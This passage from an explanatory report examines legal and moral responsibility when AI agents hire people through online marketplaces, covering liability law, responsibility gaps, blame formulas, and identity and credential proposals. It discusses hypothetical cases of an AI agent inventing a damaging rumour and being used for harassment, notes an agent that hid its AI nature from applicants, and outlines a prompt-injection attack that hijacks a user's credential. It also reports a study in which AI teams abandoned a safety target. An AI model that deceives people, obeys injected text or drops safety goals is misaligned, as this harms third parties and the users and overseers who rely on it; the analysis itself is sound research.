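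The directive would not help the café in variant (c). It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not lost trade on its own. Only human beings can claim, which rules out a café that is a company, and the directive also excludes property used exclusively for business. It is aimed at manufacturers and others who supply a product, so a claim against the baker would depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a companion law on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

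### What protects the marketplace

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of something another party wrote. If the café sued RentAHuman over a false statement in the listing, Section 230 would probably defeat the claim. The protection would be weaker if RentAHuman's own software had helped write that statement.

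A hiring marketplace completes hires and holds the money, as well as displaying text. In HomeAway v. City of Santa Monica (2019), a federal appeals court refused to let rental websites use Section 230 against a city rule that stopped them from completing bookings for unregistered homes. The court reasoned that the rule concerned transactions, not what the websites published. The café could similarly argue that its complaint is about RentAHuman paying someone to spread the rumour. Even if that argument succeeded, the café would still have to show that RentAHuman owed it a duty and broke that duty, which is difficult when nobody at the company had read the listing.

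In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for users' illegal content until the service knows about the content or, for damages claims, until it is aware of facts that make the illegality obvious. The service must then act quickly. An owner who finds the rumour listing should therefore report it at once and explain why it is false. Reporting the request for a photograph of the door would achieve little, because nothing in it is illegal.

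Marketplaces also try to limit their liability by contract. AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service* cover Claw Earn, a task marketplace that pays workers through automated contracts on a blockchain. The terms describe the company as purely a technology platform that neither guarantees nor mediates deals between users, and they disclaim all liability for those deals. A worker who accepted these terms may have trouble suing the company. The terms don't limit the café owner's claim, because the owner never accepted them.

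### Whether the worker is an employee

An employee is usually entitled to a minimum wage, paid leave and a safe workplace, while an independent contractor gets the agreed price. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's terms, workers had no employer.

Courts consider how the work is done as well as such statements, and they disagree even about the same company. JURIST's commentary compares three rulings on Uber. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers", largely because Uber controlled their fares and routes. In British law, workers fall between employees and contractors and have a right to the minimum wage. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. France's top court had reversed its own earlier position in July 2025, after Uber changed its app.

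The commentary argues that AI agents strengthen the case for treating workers as employees because they specify tasks exactly and leave little room for judgement. This is only partly convincing. A customer can specify every detail of a cake's icing without becoming the baker's employer. Courts also ask whether the worker can refuse jobs, set a price and work for others, and a person who photographs one door on the way home can do all three. The argument is stronger when the same AI agent hires someone every day, monitors them throughout the work and stops hiring them after one refusal.

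The difference can matter even for a small errand. If the AI agent pays $5 for an hour of counting the café's customers, a contractor has no minimum-wage claim to more, but an employee covered by the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is owed at least another $2.25.

### If the requester disappears or the worker gets hurt

If the marketplace already holds the payment, as RentAHuman usually does, it may not matter much if the requester disappears after the worker has finished. But an open dispute could delay the money, and the escrow contains nothing for unpaid overtime, a stolen phone or a broken leg.

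Suppose the worker the AI agent sent onto a rotten roof survived the fall with a broken leg. In most US states, an employee would receive medical costs and part of their wages through workers' compensation insurance without having to prove fault, but in return usually could not sue the employer. A contractor would have to show that somebody was careless. The building's owner might be liable for the unsafe roof, and the baker might be liable for letting software send people to places nobody had checked.

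This claim is more likely to succeed than the café's because the worker was physically injured. Under the new EU product rules, the worker could also claim against the developer if people are entitled to expect an AI agent not to send someone onto a roof without checking that the roof is safe. Compensation might be lower if the worker could see the danger. The directive excludes free software developed as a hobby, so if the AI agent ran on such software and the requester were anonymous, the worker might be able to sue only the building's owner.

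### Rules written for delivery apps

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is the EU's main attempt to protect the roughly 43 million people there who work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains that the directive presumes a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must also declare work in the country where it takes place, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

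Only four member states put the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, but in the meantime their workers mostly have to rely on older laws. Those laws can still lead to large fines. In August 2026, for example, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

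The directive fits RentAHuman poorly. It applies to platforms that organize people's work and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. Uber owns the software that directs its workers, but on RentAHuman the user's AI agent can choose the worker, write the instructions and judge the photograph. RentAHuman invites customers to "let your AI agent make the match". The marketplace could therefore argue that it only introduces the parties, while the baker could argue that a bakery isn't a platform. A court might reject the marketplace's argument because RentAHuman also holds the payment and decides disputes, but the presumption of employment would still depend on how much control RentAHuman itself had over the worker.

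The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted its first treaty on platform work in 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli call it a much-needed global minimum standard for gig workers. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, so adoption alone gives the worker at the café no new rights.

### Telling workers that the boss is software

Since August 2, 2026, article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems to design those that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It isn't obvious on RentAHuman, despite the site's name, because humans post most of the listings there. An AI agent that messages applicants in the EU should therefore identify itself. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to reveal who the user is or what the errand is for. The Act doesn't normally apply in San Francisco,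 where Luna left some job applicants unaware that it was an AI.

Stricter EU duties will cover AI systems used to recruit people, assign work according to their behaviour or traits, evaluate them or end their contracts. Companies that use such systems will have to tell workers about them and assign competent people to oversee them. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

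The Act lists these uses under the heading of employment and "access to self-employment", so they can include hiring contractors. It is less clear whether they include choosing somebody to take one photograph. If they do, a baker who uses a general-purpose AI agent for hiring might take on the heavier duties of a provider, because the Act can treat a person who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use as its provider. The harasser in variant (b) would not have the duties of a business user, which don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

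### What a named employer would solve

According to The Next Web, Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in Luna's shop and guarantees their pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The table compares this arrangement with hiring a contractor and shows the usual result, which varies between countries.

| What goes wrong | A company employs the worker | An identifiable user hires a contractor | An anonymous requester hires a contractor |
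|---|---|---|---|
| The worker isn't paid | The company owes the wages | The user owes the agreed price | The worker can count only on money in escrow |
| The worker falls from a roof | The company or its insurer often pays without proof of fault | The user pays if the worker proves carelessness | The worker relies on their own insurance or a claim against the building's owner |
| The worker carelessly knocks over a passer-by | The company pays | Usually only the worker is liable | Usually only the worker is liable |
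| The worker honestly repeats a false rumour | Possibly nobody pays | Possibly nobody pays | Possibly nobody pays |

A named employer removes most of the worker's difficulties and gives an injured passer-by a defendant who can probably pay. It helps the café in variant (c) much less, because an employee who honestly repeats the rumour has not committed malicious falsehood, so the employer isn't liable either. The café's owner would at least know whom to ask for a correction, and an employer who refused to give one after learning the truth could become liable.

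The employer named on the payslip also has to be a company with money and some control over the work. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes German food delivery, where riders may work for a subcontractor instead of the app whose orders they deliver. Germany's upper house of parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ the riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that banning subcontracting would help. A user could similarly set up a shell company to employ everyone the AI agent hires. Its name would be on the payslips, but it might have no money to compensate an injured worker.

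An employment contract for a ten-minute errand could take longer to arrange than the errand itself, so compulsory insurance might suit such work better. British drivers must carry insurance, and the insurers jointly fund a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A marketplace could add a few cents to each listing for a similar fund, which would pay for a broken leg even if nobody ever found the requester. The fund would need limits on what it covered, because insurers can estimate the cost of injuries from roof falls much more easily than the cost of damage caused by a rumour.

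## Whether anyone is morally responsible

An insurance fund can pay for a worker's broken leg without anyone deciding who was to blame. But people who suffer harm often want more than money. The café's owner might want an apology, or an explanation of why anyone would tell customers that the café was closing. Only someone who is morally responsible could give these, which roughly means someone whom others can fairly blame or ask to justify what they did. Philosophers disagree about whether someone is always morally responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm.

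### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument that variant (c), the false rumour, leaves a responsibility gap has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could foresee it.
2. No human in the task chain had enough control or foresight. The baker asked a question, the developer released a general-purpose product, and the worker repeated what the listing said.
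3. The AI agent cannot be morally responsible, because it is only a program.
4. Therefore no one is morally responsible, although it seems that someone should be.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manufacturer's instructions what the machine will do. This knowledge gives the operator control over the machine, and therefore responsibility for it. People who burn down their own house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

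Machines that learn while they operate don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The wait wasn't an ordinary defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

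The model behind an AI agent doesn't normally retrain itself during an errand. But according to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, some authors trace the problem to how opaque or complex a system is, whether or not it keeps learning. That explanation fits AI agents better, because no developer can list every errand an agent might invent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disagrees with it has to reject at least one of them.

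### Choosing to delegate

The second premise overlooks some of the baker's choices. The baker decided to use an AI agent, gave it money and let it hire people without asking the baker first. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that responsibility gaps come from how people structure delegation. Its cases include early automata and legendary beings such as the Golem, so it is more useful as a way to think about the problem than as evidence about current AI agents.

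Someone can control the decision to delegate without controlling what happens next. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but treats responsibility for one executive's wait for a lift as a separate question.

Suppose two bakers give identical AI agents the same instruction, and only one of the agents spreads a rumour. Both bakers took the same risk, so it is hard to see why one should deserve more blame than the other. The unlucky baker has damage to repair, but if the risk was reasonable, neither did anything wrong. So pointing out that the baker chose to delegate doesn't refute the argument unless the baker should have seen the danger.

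*Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that when no one seems to be responsible, responsibility should be assigned mainly to people who had some control beforehand and expected to benefit personally. In variant (c), that could include the baker, who hoped to avoid an unpaid bill, and the developer, if it makes money from the product. This is a sensible way to decide who should help the café recover. But assigning responsibility where there seemed to be none doesn't show that the baker or the developer deserved blame in the first place.

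### How much someone must foresee

If responsibility requires foreseeing the exact act, Matthias is probably right about the baker, who could not have predicted a listing that offered $10 for spreading a rumour. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets a lower standard for people who run large organizations. An oil company executive doesn't need to foresee which drilling team will skip which safety check, as long as the executive should have known that such mistakes were probable, for example because the company rewarded crews for finishing quickly.

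By this standard, the baker only needed to know that an AI agent with money and an open-ended goal might well deceive people. Whether the baker should have known this depends on how often it happens and how widely people know about it. A danger that appears once in 10,000 tasks is improbable for someone who runs one task.

The developer is in a different position. To use illustrative figures, if its AI agent carries out a million such tasks and 1 in 10,000 produces a damaging lie, the developer should expect about 100 damaging lies. It can be almost certain that some business will suffer, even though it can't know which one.

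Matthias rejects this kind of reply, arguing that statistics about a machine's reliability don't guarantee that it won't make errors and so can't settle who is responsible for one. That is a fair point about a single error, but a developer who releases a product is making a decision about all million tasks, and should consider the expected number of lies. A release can still be justified. Matthias suggests that society may knowingly accept the mistakes of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available, because the benefits are greater. A developer who makes that argument is at least answering for the decision, which is part of being responsible.

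### Whether software or a company can be responsible

*Instrumental Robots* reports that most authors in this debate accept the third premise. Christian List is an exception. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarizes his view that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, just as organizations can. People already blame companies for pollution and governments for wars, although neither is a human being.

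The comparison is of limited use to the café's owner. A company can apologize, pay compensation and change its rules because people inside it do these things. Thompson points out that even when an organization is blamed, individuals have to respond and bear the consequences. An AI agent has no staff and spends the user's money, so the user or the developer would have to put things right anyway.

Organizations can still be responsible for what their AI agents do. A developer might never have tested how its product behaves when it hires people, because each team assumed that another team had done it. It would make sense to blame the company even if no employee had neglected their own job. Thompson objects to blaming only the organization, because that excuses the members who contributed. *Mutually Enhancing Responsibility* (Constantinescu and Kaptein, 2015) argues that individual and corporate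 responsibility can strengthen each other. For example, Andon Labs could answer for dismissing the worker that its AI agent Luna had managed, and the staff who prompted Luna and reviewed its recommendation could answer for their parts in the decision.

### Denying the gap or welcoming it

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that technology does not create a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* identifies two ways of denying such a gap. One is to show that we can find someone responsible by ordinary methods, such as tracing a decision back to the people who made it. The other is to say that some harms are just accidents, for which nobody needs to be responsible.

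Matthias agrees that blameless accidents happen. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. The disagreement is about whether the rumour is also a blameless accident. It seems different because it is a lie, and lies normally come from someone who can be asked to explain them. A café owner who learns that no person made it up may still feel that someone owes them an explanation, but the feeling alone doesn't prove that anyone does.

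John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some are welcome when people face tragic choices, in which every option requires a serious moral sacrifice. Suppose that two patients urgently need medicine and an AI agent can find only one driver. If the AI agent chooses which patient gets the delivery, no person has to live with having made the choice. Variant (c) involves no tragic choice, since the AI agent could have answered the baker's question without lying to anyone.

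Danaher also describes the opposite response, "responsibilisation", in which people accept a hard choice as their own to make. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends the idea to doctors who rely on AI systems they can't check. The baker could similarly tell the owner, "My AI agent did this, and I will put it right." The baker can say this without having been at fault, and it would give the owner much of what they wanted.

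### When many people contribute

The "problem of many hands" differs from a responsibility gap in that several people may meet the conditions for responsibility, but it is hard to tell who they are or how much blame each deserves. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) introduced the problem to describe modern governments, where many officials contribute to each decision in different ways.

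Krook extends it to AI agents, citing a 2025 article by Constantinescu and Kaptein on language models in organizations. Even a single AI agent acts on instructions from its developer and its user, and on what it reads while working. If several AI agents divide the work, each adds more decisions, which makes it harder to find the person whose choice mattered.

When an AI agent hires someone for an errand, the parties may never have dealt with one another directly, and an investigator has no organization chart to consult as there would be inside one company. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes a similar difficulty with automated cars, which often come from networks of firms with no clear hierarchy and nobody whose job is to supervise the whole.

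*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the supposed AI responsibility gap is either a problem of many hands or a question about collective responsibility. This fits cases where people's small mistakes added up, but not cases where everyone took reasonable care, because further investigation would then find more people involved without finding more fault.

Thompson's solution is for an organization to appoint people in advance to watch for flaws in how it works and to correct them or recommend changes. Those people would have to answer for failing to do so. A company that lets an AI agent hire workers could give one employee this job. The baker works alone and would have to do it personally.

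Large groups also make it easier for each member to argue that someone else would have done the same thing. Any of the five workers in variant (b), the harassment case, could say this, and on RentAHuman, which has far more profiles than jobs, it is probably true. Thompson replies that if the excuse worked for one worker, it would work for all of them, and then nobody would have contributed to something they plainly did together. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other acts that were enough to produce the result.

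### A measure of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn a similar idea into a formula. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was decisive, though each still contributed. The formula measures how far each act was from being decisive:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

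Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the act decisive. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each winning voter's responsibility is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Anything that wasn't a cause has a responsibility of 0.

Suppose that in variant (b) the harasser needs any three of the five reports, and all five arrive. One worker's report would become decisive only if two of the other four were missing. That makes k equal to 2 and each worker's responsibility 1/3. The result depends on how many people the AI agent hires:

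| Workers who report | Other reports that would have to be missing (k) | Each worker's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 7 | 1/8 |

These figures are not shares of a total. Five workers' figures of 1/3 each add up to 5/3, and the user's figure is 1, because there would have been no errands without the user's instruction.

Blame also depends on what a person believed before acting. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10, because each took a one-in-ten chance of being the killer. In general, blame is the average of a person's responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each was.

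Suppose a worker at the café thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the errand was part of a malicious plan like this one:

blame = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0003

This assumes that the worker pictured a plan with five visits. If the worker pictured a stalker who needed only this one, the calculation would use 1 instead of 1/3 and give 0.001. A user who was 90% sure that the harassment would succeed has a blame of 0.9, about 2,700 times the worker's first figure and 900 times the second.

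### What the measure leaves out

The large difference between the user and the workers seems right, but the table above shows a weakness. If the harasser hired ten people instead of three, each worker's responsibility would fall from 1 to 1/8, although each would have done the same thing. If the workers had known about the harassment and helped anyway, few people would think that having more accomplices made each of them so much less responsible. Chockler and Halpern note that in American tort law, too, one wrongdoer's responsibility often doesn't shrink when another also caused the injury. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

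They also deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives. The formula applies to any cause, so the AI agent's posting of the listings scores 1, the same as the user's instruction.

Another difficulty is that people can contribute different amounts. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say that each person's responsibility is 1/2 and propose adding weights so that the larger load counts for more. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so by their own definition each person's responsibility is 1, with or without the weights.

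Duties and roles are missing too. Suppose a marketplace moderator and a curious visitor both see the rumour listing in variant (c). Either could stop it by reporting it, but both ignore it, so each failure to report has a responsibility of 1. If they had the same beliefs, they would also have the same blame. But checking listings is the moderator's job, so most people would blame the moderator more. Thompson makes a similar point about the oil company executive, who may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig but can still be one of its most important causes if he neglected his duty.

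The measure also works poorly for people who should have known better. If blame is based on users' own beliefs, a user who never thinks about what an AI agent might do has none, while one who worries about it and goes ahead has some. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 based on what they believed, but high based on what they should have known, because the danger was well documented and a simple test would have revealed the patient's condition.

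We can adjust the baker's blame in variant (c) in the same way. If a sensible user would have estimated a 1 in 100 chance of a damaging lie, the baker's blame would be 0.01 instead of 0. But we can't use the formula to determine what a sensible user would have believed, because that depends on how much a person has a duty to find out before giving software money to spend. Thompson argues that ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent, and that the standard of care should depend partly on how much is at stake.

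### Which variants contain a gap

Variant (a), in which the baker only wants information, has no responsibility gap because no wrong was done. In variant (b), the user is fully responsible because they wanted the harm, chose the means and could have stopped at any time. If the owner can't identify the user or prove the purpose of the visits, there is an accountability gap but not a responsibility gap. The workers' near-innocence doesn't create a responsibility gap either, since the user deserves the blame that they don't. Blame would be misplaced only if the public blamed a worker instead, as in a moral crumple zone.

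Only variant (c) could contain a true responsibility gap, and only if the baker had no good reason to expect this kind of behaviour, the developer tested the product properly and reduced the risks it knew about, and the worker believed the rumour and had a decent reason to repeat it without checking. The absence of criminal intent doesn't establish any of these conditions, because people can be morally at fault for carelessness that isn't a crime.

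It is unlikely that all three did everything they should have. More likely, several people are each slightly to blame for a rumour that ruins a business. The worker could have asked for a source, and the baker could have required approval for each hire. The developer knows that AI agents sometimes make things up, though it may have done all it reasonably could to prevent this. Thompson observes that an organization can cause more harm than its members are individually to blame for. If the same happened here, nobody would be responsible for part of the loss.

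## Identities and records that could make the chain traceable

If everyone in a task chain acted reasonably, there is nobody to blame, however good the records are. But the café's owner will probably get stuck much earlier, with a display name that can't be traced to anyone or a listing that nobody can connect to a user. Researchers, lawyers and standards bodies have proposed ways to fix these problems, many borrowed from systems that already identify aircraft, websites and companies.

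### A serial number for each AI agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system (roughly, one user's session with it). The ID would work like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular plane and leads to its maintenance history. An AI agent's ID would lead to a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any AI agents that created it or that it has created. Later proposals build on this one.

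The company that runs the AI system would issue the ID, and the AI agent would send it with each request to an outside service. Chan and colleagues write that services such as crowdwork platforms might ask for an ID, because an AI system that can contact people can do much more in the world.

The service would have to check that nobody had altered the ID on the way, that the company named on it had issued it, and that it belonged to the AI agent presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures already handle the first two checks. The third is harder because an attacker could copy a valid ID and attach it to another AI agent. To prevent this, the issuer has to bind the ID to what its own AI agent sends. An authentic ID can also lead to outdated information. For example, when Chan and colleagues were writing, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document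 that described its risks.

The links between AI agents would be the most useful part in the café case. If the user's AI agent started five helpers with separate marketplace accounts, and each helper's ID pointed to the AI agent that created it, a simple search would connect the accounts. Chan and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that creates several others to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the IDs back to the original AI agent and its user. They note that the police could probably trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time.

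A user can break the link by copying the plan into a new session by hand or borrowing someone else's ID. An AI agent on the user's own computer has no outside company to issue it an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a service that would issue IDs to such users automatically, as Let's Encrypt does with website certificates. That would keep hobbyists from losing access to services, but an ID that anyone can get automatically shows little more than that the same software has come back, which the keys RentAHuman uses already show.

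### A signed permission from the user

An ID doesn't show that anyone authorized the AI agent to hire people. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed that users issue a signed credential to show this. Anyone dealing with the agent could then verify that it is an AI, whom it acts for, and whether that person has permitted the action. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another or let an app read their calendar.

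The baker might sign a credential that names the AI agent, lets it hire people on RentAHuman for up to $10 an errand and $50 in total, and expires on Friday. The signature covers the whole text, so changing $50 to $500 would invalidate it. RentAHuman would check the signature, the date and the limits before publishing each listing. If RentAHuman kept a copy of the credential, an investigator could trace the listing to the baker without needing the conversation on the baker's laptop.

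That identity is only as traceable as the account or credential behind it. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity, but a disposable email address would leave the café's owner no closer to knowing who was using it.

The limits in this example also wouldn't stop the rumour in variant (c), because that listing pays only $10. A credential restricted to "observation and photographs" might stop it, but software would then have to decide whether a listing fits those words. South and colleagues suggest translating permissions from ordinary language into fixed rules that people can audit. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that choosing the right scope may also depend on a model. That model could misread the baker's restriction, just as the AI agent misjudged the baker's goal.

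Cryptography is better at enforcing numerical limits. An AI agent with $50 to spend could authorize a helper to spend $10 of it, and the helper could not raise its own limit. The survey also describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. This comes closer to addressing the problem in variant (b), where the visits matter in combination, but someone has to anticipate the harmful combination.

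A valid credential proves that an AI agent had permission to act for someone, but not that the person wanted a particular action. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an attack they think is possible, though they did not observe it on RentAHuman, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI agent reads online. The agent might then post the attacker's listing with the baker's genuine credential. A thief who copied the credential could do the same, which is why the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2026), finalized guidelines in September on protecting such tokens from misuse.

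### A company for AI agents to act through

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think that the law needs something more durable than a session. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the new connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and none of the rest acknowledges the decision to use that network.

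One proposed solution is the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. One AI agent would hold the A-corp's master key and give other agents tokens with narrower permissions, such as reading network settings or spending up to $100. Every act would carry a signature that can be traced through the tokens to the A-corp, and from there to its human owners. Banks and marketplaces would check the signatures against a public registry, which does not exist yet.

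Arbel and colleagues also hope A-corps would let the law deter AI agents directly. The agents in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve anything, so they would share control only with agents that had similar goals and would avoid expensive lawsuits. No such market exists yet to test this prediction, but the proposal can help with tracing even if the prediction is wrong.

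An A-corp would give the worker at the café a definite party who owed the $5. It would also give the café someone to sue in variant (c), because anything an AI agent did with the A-corp's key would count as the A-corp's own act. A claim for malicious falsehood might still fail, since a court would have to decide what malice means in a company managed only by software.

Winning might not help much either, because under the limited liability that Arbel and colleagues favour, owners normally risk only what they have put in. If the baker had put $200 into the A-corp and the rumour cost the café $20,000, the café could recover 1% of its loss. Courts can already make owners pay personally if they underfund a company or use it for fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily with A-corps. They would also accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary in practice.

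They doubt that enough people would register voluntarily. The café never chose to deal with the AI agent, so it could not insist that the agent be registered, and a marketplace may prefer not to ask about registration. They would eventually require AI agents that take significant public actions to be registered, and require businesses to check the registration. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, so it would probably not apply to a $5 photograph.

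It is unclear how much the café's owner could find out alone. Arbel and colleagues want A-corps to disclose their owners, but they also write that the credential need not reveal the owner to the other party in ordinary business, just as a shop can accept a card while the bank keeps the cardholder's details. The café's owner could find the baker in minutes if the registry let anyone look up an A-corp's owner, but would still need a court order if it restricted such searches.

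### What is in use in 2026

Many of the technical parts are old. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published OAuth 2.0 in 2012. In 2020 it added a way for one token to name both a user and the software acting for them. Engineers have since submitted drafts that adapt OAuth to AI agents. Anyone can submit a draft, but it becomes a standard only if the IETF approves it.

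Payment companies have concentrated on shopping. In September 2025, Google published a protocol in which the user signs a "mandate" setting out what an AI agent may buy, and Visa and Mastercard announced schemes of their own that year. Such a scheme could help show that the baker had approved a deposit on RentAHuman, but the payment record wouldn't include the instructions the AI agent then gave the workers.

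In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the first comments and still invites more. In August, NIST wrote that many of the difficulties are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". The OpenID Foundation (2026), the body behind OpenID Connect, told NIST that people and AI agents expect more detailed control than the current infrastructure provides.

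Even when finished, the project might not cover errands that AI agents hire people to do. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project is not aimed at outside AI agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may include them. A hiring marketplace deals with such agents. According to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, NIST also treats chains in which one AI agent starts another, which then calls a third, as an open question.

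Companies can already buy tools for controlling their own AI agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring. It could help a large bakery chain supervise its agents, but someone using an agent on a laptop to harass people has no reason to install it.

### What a marketplace could require

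A marketplace can act before common standards exist, because it controls the listing form, the accounts and usually the money. It could start by checking requesters as well as workers. On RentAHuman in February, Mehta and Deshkumar found identity-verification badges on worker profiles, but requesters were almost always labeled only "human".

An accurate label would need to show both the channel through which the listing arrived, which RentAHuman's server already records, and whether the marketplace had verified a person or company behind the account. Workers would then know more about who was hiring them, though an AI agent using a browser would still look like a person. The harasser in variant (b) could pass an identity check as easily as the baker, and some workers might trust the errand more because the account was marked as verified.

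The marketplace could also require a stated purpose for each task, which would restore some of the context lost when the AI agent turns the user's question into a listing. It shouldn't publish the purpose, because a statement like "To find out whether this café is about to close" could start a rumour. It could keep a copy and show the purpose only to the worker it is about to assign, who could still decline. It should also record whether the user or the AI agent wrote the statement, because an AI agent might guess. A harasser would lie about the purpose, but the marketplace would have a record of the false statement.

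RentAHuman could change its escrow system so that requesters must accept the work or refuse it with reasons by a fixed date. The worker would then have something specific to dispute, and the marketplace would have a record that a person or software had responded to the result. But AI agents can produce endless plausible reasons, so a person would still have to decide the disputes.

These records are useful only if the marketplace keeps them long enough. The false murder tip in Philadelphia took 81 days to trace and report, so records deleted after 30 days would have been gone by then. A year might be reasonable for listings, credentials and approvals, with a shorter period for photographs and proof of identity, which would do more damage if leaked.

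Finally, a marketplace could have a reviewer read all the errands aimed at the same person or address together. This would catch the café's five listings, which keyword rules would miss. The café's owner could also have a right to ask which listings had named the café, but the marketplace would have to confirm that the requester was the owner. Otherwise, a stalker could use the same procedure to learn who had been asking about a victim.

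### Giving one AI agent responsibility for safety

Records don't prevent harm unless someone reads them in time and has the power to act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how this can go wrong among AI agents that work together. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500.

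No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27. Even without a single false alarm, the average cost would be:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

Srinivasan and colleagues tested which goal AI agents would compromise. In some runs, one agent wrote the program, while in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

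The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single AI agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable model), 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and five or less for the other two models. A capable model doesn't always have a large gap, however. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation.

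Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The coders mostly kept to their own parts. Teams tested the finished program less often than a single AI agent did, and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one.

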